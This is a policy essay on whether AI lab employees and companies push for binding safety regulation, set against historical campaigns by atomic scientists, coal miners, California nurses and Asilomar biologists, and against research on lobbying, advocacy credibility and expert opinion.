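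His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine and expel its members because federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. If Congress gave an AI body the same backing, its decisions would bind developers, who could otherwise leave if they disliked a test result.

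Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. A cartel usually restricts supply or fixes prices, and nobody has shown that the three companies plan either. But a cost that is the same for every developer can also protect large companies. If testing each new model cost $10 million, one test would take 0.02 per cent of a developer's annual revenue of $50 billion, but 5 per cent of an annual revenue of $200 million. Exempting small developers would remove the cost, although customers might then avoid models that lacked the body's approval.

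Gomez's concern is reasonable, and the answer depends on details the companies have not settled, such as whether smaller rivals and members of the public would sit on the board and whether the government would approve the tests. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the three founding companies also disagree with one another over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

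### Campaign money

Companies and executives also try to influence who writes the laws. Much of their money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants one national framework instead of separate state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

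Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not commit OpenAI to the committee's positions. Still, an OpenAI researcher who campaigned for a state safety bill in her spare time would have been working against a committee that her company's president helped fund. OpenAI's call for national rules conflicts with the committee's stated aim only if Congress blocks state laws without passing a strong law of its own.

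Meta separately put $65 million into the midterm elections and then took back $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz also quotes another observer, who concluded that opponents of regulation were spending much less than they had advertised and that safety groups were stronger than people in Washington had predicted.

The Democratic majority elected to the House is weak evidence of how AI money affected the results, since the committees on both sides of the AI debate support candidates from both parties. A committee's win rate would not be conclusive either, because donors like to back candidates who are already ahead. The exit poll mentioned earlier suggests that money could not stop AI from becoming a campaign issue.

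Laboratory employees can also donate to candidates. In this cycle, federal law capped gifts to a candidate at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and a general election together. If 300 researchers each gave one candidate the maximum for both elections, she would receive $2.1 million. That money would be more useful to her than the same sum in a super PAC, because she would control the message and broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates shortly before an election. Hashim's colleague Veronica Irwin has examined donations by Anthropic and OpenAI employees and suggests that such direct gifts may be an overlooked advantage for the safety movement. Outsiders can trace these donations because federal records name the employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200, but the records do not show what a donor hoped to achieve.

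### Shares, tender offers and public listings

Most of these employees own shares in the company they want regulated. The evidence is mixed on whether this discourages them from speaking out.

The clearest case of financial pressure on staff is OpenAI's old exit agreement, which made departing employees' vested equity conditional on their silence. A private company can also apply pressure through tender offers, in which investors buy shares from its staff. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, these sales may be the only way for staff to turn shares into cash, and the company decides who takes part. In 2024, former OpenAI employees worried that the company would exclude them. OpenAI then promised to treat current and former staff alike.

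Wealth alone does not seem to keep employees quiet. Anthropic's employees have large paper gains, yet they signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and because its chief executive also signed the letter. The 15 OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 in 2024 are better evidence, since they held a stake in a company that opposed the bill.

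Shares give an employee a stronger interest in her company's lead than in the absence of regulation. A rule that slowed every developer equally might cost Anthropic's shareholders little, and could help them if it kept rivals from catching up. Employees with equity should therefore be more comfortable with rules that bind the whole industry than with a promise that binds only their employer. The July letter is consistent with this explanation, but also with a sincere belief that no company can safely slow down alone.

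In the months before a public listing, securities law limits what a company may say publicly, and its lawyers usually want employees to be careful too. Early shareholders typically cannot sell for up to six months after the listing. The company then no longer controls who can sell, and staff who have sold have less to lose by criticising it. The listing also gives employees the federal protection for reports of securities fraud described earlier. If criticism from Anthropic's staff rises sharply once they are free to sell, that will suggest that holding shares had discouraged them from speaking, although newly rich people also leave their jobs for other reasons.

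### Sincere demand or regulatory capture

A company may support regulation because it wants to be careful and needs its rivals to follow the same rules, or because it hopes for regulatory capture. People who accuse a company of regulatory capture often mean opposite things by the term.

*Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that Trump's 2025 draft order blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", in which safety-minded companies exaggerate the danger to win strict rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Hashim and Mowshowitz suspect Anthropic of instead writing weak rules that protect its own business. The leaked draft bill seems to fit their suspicion better, because its stop order is almost impossible to obtain and so would do nothing to hold back a startup.

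The second kind of capture is also the one specialists mostly fear. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen said companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the control of information. Anthropic's draft combined agenda-setting with direct advocacy, since a ready-made bill is both a request and a starting point for everyone else's amendments.

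The interviews record what a small group of experts believed in 2024, before any of the state frontier laws had passed, so they cannot show how often capture happens. Proving capture also requires evidence that the public got a worse rule than it would otherwise have had, not just that a company influenced the rule. For example, legislators clarified the Illinois audit rules partly at Anthropic's request, but the changes may have made the audits easier to carry out.

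Actions that could hurt a company are better evidence of its sincerity than endorsements. Anthropic's lobbying against the 2025 moratorium brought it the hostility of the White House, and letting METR in exposed it to scrutiny before its competitors faced any. Both suggest that the company is sincere, but the draft bill is evidence against this because Anthropic abandoned its own condition for preemption when it thought outsiders would not find out. Fear of a vindictive administration could explain why the bill's federal stop power is weak, but not why the bill would also override state laws.

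The draft is also hard to reconcile with the usual argument for binding rules. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a company holds back if it trusts the law to restrain its rivals. A power that the government can hardly ever use against Anthropic is just as hard to use against a more reckless developer, so it gives Anthropic little reason to hold back. Wiblin found the company's thinking confusing for this reason. A developer worried mainly about its competitors would want an effective stop order, with safeguards against selective use.

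Anthropic's revised text will be better evidence of its position than its explanations. Licensing evaluators and giving state attorneys general a role in seeking stop orders would each take some control from the company without giving the president more discretion. Comparing what each developer tells legislators in private with what it says in public would also help, but this is seldom possible without a leak. OpenAI's response to the Massachusetts proposal could show whether its support for mandatory rules extends to a state that wants them first.

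## How atomic scientists, miners and nurses sought binding rules

Atomic scientists in 1946, coal miners in 1969 and California's nurses in 1999 won binding rules that their employers opposed. In 1975 a group of biologists instead wrote limits for their own research, but those limits never became a federal statute.

| | Atomic scientists | Coal miners | California nurses | Biologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
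| Demand | Civilian control at home, international control abroad | Compensation for lung disease, less dust, safer mines | A limit on patients per nurse | Precautions matched to each experiment's risk |
| Leverage | Prestige and expertise | A strike | Lobbying, protests and a lawsuit | Control of their own experiments |
| Employer's position | The Army backed a rival bill | Coal companies resisted | Hospitals objected | Universities wanted research to resume |
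| From campaign to law | About 10 months | About 4 months for a state law, 13 for a federal one | Six or seven years, then four more until it took effect | No federal statute |
| Enforcer | Atomic Energy Commission | Interior Department, later the Labor Department | State health department | Agencies that fund research |

People remember the atomic scientists, miners and nurses because they won, so their campaigns cannot be used to estimate how often such efforts succeed. They are better evidence of what workers can get written into law and how well those provisions last.

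### Atomic scientists against the Army's bill

In October 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, Congress took up the May-Johnson bill. The bill would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control of all atomic energy, with up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy, according to the American Physical Society. Many physicists who had built the bomb believed that the bill threatened their whole discipline.

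The scientists' wartime employer wanted the bill passed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, testified in favour, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's two leading science administrators. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer also found it acceptable. The opposition came largely from less famous scientists at the project's sites in Chicago and Oak Ridge. The opponents won even though Belfield's condition that experts be united was not met.

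Without striking, the atomic scientists lobbied in Washington, spoke to the press and sent the House Military Affairs Committee so many protests that it began to rewrite the bill. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The scientists had unusual authority because they had just produced the most powerful weapon in history and few politicians understood how it worked. By January 1946 the groups at the various sites had grown into the Federation of American Scientists, according to *Scientists and public issues* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1982).

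President Truman withdrew his support for the bill in late 1945. That December, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute. The physicist Edward Condon was the committee's scientific adviser. Groves opposed the new bill too. According to Atomic Archive, he objected that its security was weak, that it gave the military too small a role, and that it required commissioners to work full time. The Senate nevertheless passed it unanimously, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

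The scientists won a full-time civilian commission but lost much of the argument over secrecy. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, senators tightened the bill. The final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States. Senators also added a military committee to advise the commissioners.

The scientists' larger defeat was over international control, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* gives as a founding aim. The American government proposed an international authority over atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The scientists had influence in Congress but not over the Soviet government. Campaigners for red lines on AI also face a reluctant government, but in their case it is their own.

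The federation says it was "instrumental" in passing the Act. This is plausible, since the scientists protested before Truman changed his mind, but some of his advisers also disliked how little control the May-Johnson bill gave the president.

The Act was also a limited success for safety. It settled who would run atomic energy but not how safe a reactor had to be, and it made the commission responsible for both developing the technology and controlling it. By the 1960s critics complained that the commission's radiation rules were too lax, and Congress later abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency.

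### Miners, an explosion and a strike

On 20 November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The disaster drew national attention to mine safety, and miners used that attention to press their complaints about black lung, an incurable disease that many of them had from breathing coal dust. Scientists had established by the 1950s that coal dust alone could cause the disease, but coal companies and many of their doctors continued to play it down, and sick miners struggled to get compensation.

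In February 1969 about 40,000 West Virginia miners went on strike without the approval of their union's national leaders. The strike lasted about three weeks, until the governor signed a law that let miners claim compensation for black lung. That December Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which limited the dust in the air, provided for compensation, and required four inspections a year of every underground mine and two of every surface mine.

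*A Scourge Returns* (Arnold, 2016) credits the federal law to the miners' strike, though it dates the strike to 1968. The explosion at Farmington might have produced a federal safety law on its own, as a mine explosion in Illinois had in 1952. But the dust limit and the compensation scheme are good evidence of the miners' own influence, because the miners had demanded both and the explosion had nothing to do with lung disease.

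Deaths in American coal mines fell, though not at once. Federal figures show 311 in 1968, 203 in 1969, 260 in 1970 (the first year of the new law) and 132 in 1973. The fall is smaller without Farmington, which accounts for a quarter of the 1968 total. The industry was also moving towards surface mining, which is safer. Still, deaths roughly halved between 1970 and 1973 while the number of miners grew slightly, and the new inspections probably contributed.

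In the early 1970s, black lung affected about a third of miners who had worked underground for more than 25 years. The most severe form affected nearly 3.5 per cent of these long-serving miners in 1974 and only 0.33 per cent in 2000, but by 2012 the figure was back to 3.23 per cent, Arnold reports. The data come from a voluntary screening programme that fewer than a third of miners use, but later checks suggested that the figures were not too high.

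The law had remained in force throughout. Terry Lilly, a former foreman, told Arnold that staff at his mine knew when inspectors were coming and would put dust monitors under vents, where the air was fresh. He said he had felt able to halt unsafe work when the union was stronger, but later he had to carry on or lose his job. An industry spokesman denied that companies tell employees to ignore safety rules. Researchers also blame thinner coal seams, which force miners to cut through more rock and breathe in more silica. Both explanations may be right, since the old dust limit gave less protection once the dust became more toxic.

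Lilly's account is relevant to the debates over AI audits in California and Illinois. A developer that knows the date of its yearly audit can prepare for it, as Lilly's mine did. Evaluators with continuing access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, are harder to mislead.

*Submission of mandatory respiratory health examinations among US coal miners* explains that in 1977 Congress also moved enforcement from the Interior Department to a new agency in the Labor Department. In 2014 that agency lowered the dust limit from 2.0 to 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre and required mines to monitor dust continuously.

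### Nurses and a number anyone can count

California's nurses could not point to a single disaster like the Farmington mine explosion. When a ward has too few nurses, somebody may miss a change in a patient's condition, but it is hard to attribute any particular death to the shortage. The California Nurses Association, a union, began pressing for a legal limit on patients per nurse in the early 1990s. Governor Pete Wilson vetoed a bill in 1998, and his successor, Gray Davis, signed one in October 1999.

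Hospitals argued that there was too little evidence to set safe minimum staffing levels, according to *Nurses' Working Conditions*. In 1996 the Institute of Medicine, which advised Congress, had also found the evidence insufficient to support specific ratios. California's legislators responded by requiring minimums but leaving the numbers to the state health department.

The dispute then moved to the department. For ordinary medical and surgical wards, the hospitals' association proposed ten patients per nurse and the nurses' union proposed three. The department chose six from January 2004 and five from 2005. Across hospital units, the ratios ranged from two patients per nurse in intensive care to six in psychiatric units (Leonard Davis Institute of Health Economics, 2010).

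In November 2004 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger issued an emergency regulation postponing the five-patient limit until 2008. His administration cited a shortage of nurses and the cost to hospitals. The union protested at his public appearances and sued. In March 2005 a judge ruled that the administration had exceeded its powers, and in November the governor dropped his appeal. The nurses could sue because they had a statute to rely on, unlike Google's staff when the company deleted its pledge on weapons.

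The law also had weaknesses. The health department could order a hospital to correct a violation, but there were no fixed fines until a 2019 statute set them at $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for later ones.

#### Did the ratios save lives?

The best-known study is *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010). In 2006, two years after the ratios took effect, the researchers surveyed nurses in California and in two states without such a law, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They combined answers from 22,336 hospital nurses with records of 1.1 million surgical patients in 444 hospitals.

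| | California | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patients per nurse, all units | 4.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Average on medical and surgical wards | 4.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Nurses on those wards with five patients or fewer | 88% | 19% | 33% |
| Nurses with high burnout | 29% | 34% | 36% |
| Rise in the odds of death for each extra patient per nurse | 13% | 10% | 6% |

The figures on deaths account for patients' illnesses and each hospital's size, technology and teaching role. Slightly under 1 per cent of surgical patients died within 30 days, or about 100 in every 10,000. In California, one more patient per nurse would be associated with about 13 more deaths among those 10,000. Aiken and colleagues estimated that with California's average staffing, surgical deaths would have been 13.9 per cent lower in New Jersey and 10.6 per cent lower in Pennsylvania.

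These estimates concern staffing, not the law. The researchers surveyed nurses only once and had no figures from before 2004, so they could not show how much difference the law had made, and they acknowledged that they could not establish causation. Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in ways they did not measure. More than half of California's hospitals already met the ratios when the law passed. Only 35 per cent of the nurses contacted responded, though a follow-up survey of those who had not replied found similar workloads.

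*The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules* reports that evaluations of California's nurse staffing law found mixed effects on patients' health but improvements in staffing. Some of that improvement might have happened without the law. California Healthline's *California Hospitals Added RNs in Response to Nurse Staffing Law* reports that nursing care also increased in a comparison group of hospitals, from 5.75 to 6.22 hours per patient day. The law probably did improve staffing, and better staffing probably saves lives, but nobody has measured with confidence how many lives the law saved.

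### Biologists who wrote their own limits

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species and insert them into bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might carry a cancer gene as a result. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide how to resume.

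*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, researchers were to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they were to use air locks, shower on the way out, and work with bacteria that could not spread outside the laboratory. They were to put off some experiments altogether, such as cloning toxin genes. But until governments wrote their own codes, the organisers could only urge scientists to use the proposals as a guide.

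The proposals gained some legal force in June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on them. Johnson (1982) explains in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines bound only NIH-funded research at first, that other federal agencies then imposed them on the scientists they funded, and that most companies chose to comply. A university that broke the rules could lose its grants, but this penalty didn't apply to companies without federal money.

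Commercial interest strained the arrangement almost immediately. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had both signed Berg's letter. In 1977 researchers at Boyer's university cloned a rat insulin gene in a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They continued for several weeks after discovering the breach and eventually destroyed the clones.

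Boyer's company, Genentech, lawfully avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene. This method was arguably also safer, because the guidelines mainly addressed unknown fragments of natural DNA.

The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that Congress would legislate. Proposals ranged from a total moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Committees in both houses approved bills, but neither bill reached a vote of the full chamber, partly because scientists opposed them. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 participants at a research conference wrote to Congress to oppose Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. By then, several originators of the guidelines thought they had greatly overstated the danger.

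*Pathogen Security* praises this outcome and says biologists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. The guidelines were also easy to relax as evidence accumulated. In 1981 the NIH exempted research with the weakened bacterium used in about 80 per cent of studies. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, had by then proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions the NIH funded, according to Johnson.

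Johnson adds that several state and local governments did legislate. Time's *Doomsday* reported, for example, that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in February 1977 with standards slightly stricter than the NIH's, after Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had paused some experiments at the council's request.

Asilomar worked for biologists who wanted to resume their research safely and keep control of it. It is a poor model for binding frontier AI developers, because they do not depend on government research grants. The nearest equivalent would be to make safety rules a condition of government contracts, but this would have little effect on a company that could do without such contracts.

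### Four possible conditions for success

The successful campaigns suggest four conditions that might help workers win a binding rule: a visible disaster, a measurable standard, the ability to stop work, and allies in the legislature.

| | Visible disaster | Measurable standard | Ability to stop work | Legislative allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No | Not used | Yes |
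| Miners | Farmington | Dust in the air | Used | Yes |
| Nurses | No | Patients per nurse | Not decisive | Yes |
| Biologists | No | Partly, in the containment levels | Used on their own research | Yes |

None of the four conditions separates the three successful campaigns from Asilomar. Allies in the legislature were present in every case, the nurses won without a disaster, and the atomic scientists won without a measurable standard or a strike. The conditions are therefore hypotheses, and testing them would also require a list of failed campaigns. If nine in ten successful campaigns followed a disaster but nine in ten failed ones did too, there would be little evidence that disasters help.

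The experience of nurses in other states suggests that a countable standard and the ability to strike are not enough to win binding rules. These nurses could propose the same ratios as California's nurses, and many could strike. Yet by September 2009, according to Aiken and colleagues, California was still the only state with minimum ratios, although 17 states had introduced staffing bills without passing them. New Jersey required hospitals only to report their staffing, and Oregon regulated how hospitals decided it. Like California's SB 53, these laws set no minimum standard. In 2018, Massachusetts voters rejected fixed ratios by more than two to one.

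A measurable standard may matter more after a law passes than before. A nurse can count her patients, so she knows when her hospital breaks a limit on patients per nurse and can prove it. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, but some of their demands are easy to check. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model helps to improve its successors. Compliance can be checked by counting the days, whereas a court has to interpret "reasonable care". However, a developer could wait out the period without learning anything about the model's safety.

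How much a disaster helps workers win binding rules depends on what they are already demanding. Miners used the Farmington mine explosion to win rules on dust, which had not caused it. The attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, gave AI practitioners a smaller opportunity, but the employees' letter that followed contained no specific rule for legislators to adopt.

The miners' strike is also an imperfect precedent for AI researchers, whose strikes over product safety have weaker legal protection and whose work may soon be automated. The biologists who met at Asilomar had shown that they could stop work and had allies in Congress who wanted to legislate, but many of them opposed a statute once they had rules they could accept. AI practitioners who obtain good voluntary safeguards from their employers may also be tempted to stop asking for a law, even though those safeguards would not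 bind a less careful competitor.

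## What research says about the effect of such advocacy

The online archive Collective Action in Tech is a partial list of technology workers' campaigns, including failed ones, compiled from press reports of petitions, protests and strikes. Two studies have used it to describe what technology workers do, but neither measures how often their campaigns succeed. Political scientists have measured influence over legislation more systematically, though not for AI.

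### What technology workers have demanded

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024), Nedzhvetskaya and Tan selected 25 actions involving AI between 2010 and 2020 from more than 300 in the archive. They define AI workers broadly, so the list includes Uber drivers and content moderators as well as engineers. They wanted to explain why workers protest. Workers often do so because managers disagree with them about whether a product does harm or what to do about it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan did not systematically record whether each protest succeeded.

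The table sorts the 25 actions by target, judging by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's descriptions.

| Target | Actions |
|---|---|
| A technology company | 18 |
| Universities, researchers, a publisher or the industry in general | 4 |
| Nobody, because workers built their own platform | 2 |
| A court | 1 |
| A legislature | 0 |

British Uber drivers sued in the Netherlands over dismissals by algorithm, using an article of EU data protection law. Like California's nurses, they had a binding rule to enforce.

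The workers' arguments also differed from those in recent safety letters. In 15 of the 25 actions, they claimed a say in how others used what they had made. In only eight, they relied on knowing a system better than outsiders do, which is the main claim practitioners make when they warn legislators about catastrophic risks.

Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that workers should also press for change from inside companies, because governments often rely on powerful technology companies to increase national power and so hesitate to restrain them. Reis does not test this argument, and the state laws passed since 2025 count somewhat against it. A company can also abandon what its workers win, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

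In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) used a larger part of the archive, the entries labelled "ethics" up to 2021. They counted 150 separate actions and sorted them by the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent protest. Of these actions, 73 were letters or petitions and 11 were protest strikes. The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workforce.

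Boag and colleagues criticised Belfield's framework for relying on a handful of famous campaigns, but they too picked successful campaigns as illustrations and did not calculate a success rate. In one, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a registry of Muslims in the United States. The first Trump administration did not pursue one, though it may have had other reasons. In another, Amazon staff campaigned from 2018 against selling facial recognition to the police, and Amazon suspended those sales in June 2020, during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and activism had prepared a solution for companies to adopt when the pressure came. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that without legislation the companies could resume sales.

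The researchers observe that letters seem to have become less effective. In 2017 and 2018, 1 to 3 per cent of a company's staff could sometimes win by creating bad publicity. Companies then learned that they could wait for the publicity to pass if staff did nothing more. Google's different responses to the letters of 2018 and 2026 fit this account, though the military contracts at stake had also become more valuable. The researchers borrow a principle from the union organiser Jane McAlevey, that "high concession costs require high power". A binding rule is usually a larger concession for a company than a promise, so by this principle a letter alone should seldom win one.

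### What happens to the organisers

For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers at 28 American workplaces. They recruited through social media, an organisers' online group, a conference and personal contacts, so their sample leaves out people who never tried to organise and probably under-represents those who gave up. They looked for gains including community and organising experience, but did not measure changes in company policy or law.

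The interviews are better evidence of how campaigns fail. At one company, a union dissolved after managers offered every employee money to leave and most accepted. Other unions disappeared when a buyer acquired the company and did not have to recognise them. A start-up lost its funding after a union campaign became public, and its managers told staff that voting for the union would probably destroy the company. Workers whose visas depended on their employer feared deportation if they supported a union openly. That fear could also affect AI laboratories, which recruit researchers internationally, but Google is much less vulnerable than a start-up to investors withdrawing.

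In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) come closest to a statistical test. They found that when workers took part in social activism, labour activism became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. They think social campaigns lead to labour organising by building solidarity among staff and bringing them into conflict with managers. But managers who handle disputes badly might provoke both kinds of activism, which would make the first look like a cause of the second. The study also measures whether more activism followed, not whether it succeeded, so a failed petition that led to a failed union drive would still support the theory.

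### Experts with and against their industry

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of lobbying in the United States, avoids some of these problems. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues chose lobbyists at random from federal disclosure records and asked which issue each had worked on most recently. This gave them 98 issues, many of which the press had barely covered. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues through two Congresses, from 1999 to 2002.

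On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about 52 per cent of the time, while the side with more high-level government allies won about 78 per cent of the time. Some officials may have joined the side they expected to win, so the second figure probably overstates how much allies help.

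Money may still help despite the weak result. Rich and poor organisations often lobbied on the same side, which made the two sides' resources more equal. Existing policy also reflects the earlier victories of powerful groups, who then need only prevent change.

Practitioners who oppose their industry can take some encouragement from this, since being outspent does not always mean losing. But they usually want a new law, and to overcome the advantage of existing policy they need the support of a governor or legislative leaders more than they need signatures. SB 1047 passed California's legislature, but the governor vetoed it. Four years is also a fairer test than one, so it is too early to call the July 2026 letter a failure.

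Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular federal policy change, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then estimated how well the views of people at the median and 90th percentile of income, and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, predicted adoption.

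| Predictor | Estimated effect on adoption |
|---|---|
| Median-income citizens | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.56 |

Each predictor runs from 0 to 1, so the estimates are comparable. Once the model accounted for the other two predictors, the views of ordinary citizens had almost no effect. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured. When Gilens and Page separated business groups from mass-membership groups, business groups had the larger estimated effect (0.43, against 0.24).

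Other political scientists disputed the result. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical method could miss real influence by the middle class. Peter Enns pointed out that the views of different income groups tend to move together, so the middle class often gets what it wants anyway. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the affluent and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent.

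Gilens and Page replied that a group can get what it wants without having any influence, if a more powerful group happens to want the same thing. This makes the influence of AI practitioners hard to measure. When Anthropic's engineers and executives both support a bill and it passes, the engineers may have had great influence or none. Their influence can be distinguished from that of executives only when the two groups disagree, and there are few such cases, one being SB 1047, over which some employees contradicted their companies and lost.

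Neither side in this debate measured experts as a separate group. The estimates suggest that practitioners do better with business support than without it, but the full model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Much of the rest could depend on the circumstances of a particular bill, including whether a credible engineer testifies at the right moment.

### Whether warnings persuade

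Some scientists avoid advocacy because they fear it will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this fear in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six posts by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. Participants rated him about equally credible in five of the posts, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated him less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the posts.

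Scientists can therefore ask for a law without automatically losing trust, though the effect may depend on the law. An AI researcher may lose more trust by calling for a ban on a popular product than by calling for independent testing. The experiment also tested only a single post by an unfamiliar academic, so its result may not apply to laboratory engineers. They have inside knowledge that an academic lacks, but people may suspect them of promoting their employer or resenting it.

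Open partisanship is riskier. In a 2021 experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang told some participants that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who learned this trusted the journal much less and requested fewer of its articles on vaccines. They also had less trust in scientists in general, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. AI practitioners who endorse candidates might likewise lose some of the audience they need for a bipartisan law.

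Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of warnings about AI in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the objection that letters about extinction distract the public from bias and exploitation, at least in the short term. However, legislators' attention may be more limited than the public's, and someone can worry more about AI without supporting a particular law.

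Polls on the 2023 pause letter give a rough idea of how expert disagreement affects support for a policy. The polling company YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a more neutral question and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. More balanced information may explain the gap of 7 to 10 points, but so could differences between the samples, since respondents were not randomly assigned to the two polls.

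Legislators matter more than the public for most bills, and Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff ran a field experiment on them with The Future Society, which later helped manage the Red Lines call. They emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and others only described the organisation. Expert information and stories each increased engagement by roughly 30 per cent compared with the plain description. An engineer who can describe what happened in her own laboratory offers both. But the researchers measured engagement with the emails, such as clicks on links, which is weak evidence of how legislators will vote.

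These experiments do not show what effect practitioners' current warnings have. A useful survey experiment would give every respondent the same proposed law but vary whether a current employee, a former employee, a professor or a chief executive supported it, and whether the employer agreed. It would measure support for that law rather than general concern about AI.

### Whether the signatories speak for their field

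*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 70 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The fears in the open letters are therefore common in the field.

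Support for slowing down was weaker. The researchers asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current pace | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

About 35 per cent of the published researchers who responded to the survey wanted slower progress, and 38 per cent wanted it faster. This suggests that the signatories of the pause letter, who had asked for a halt six months earlier, held a minority view among published researchers. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, so the error in these figures may be larger than the gap of three percentage points between the two groups.

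The Pew Research Center asked more directly about regulation in 2024. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts working in the United States, most of whom it found through conference programmes. Among the experts, 56 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 58 per cent of the public. Practitioners who call for regulation therefore have the support of most of these experts, but the question did not mention audits, fines or shutdown powers, and support often falls once people see the details.

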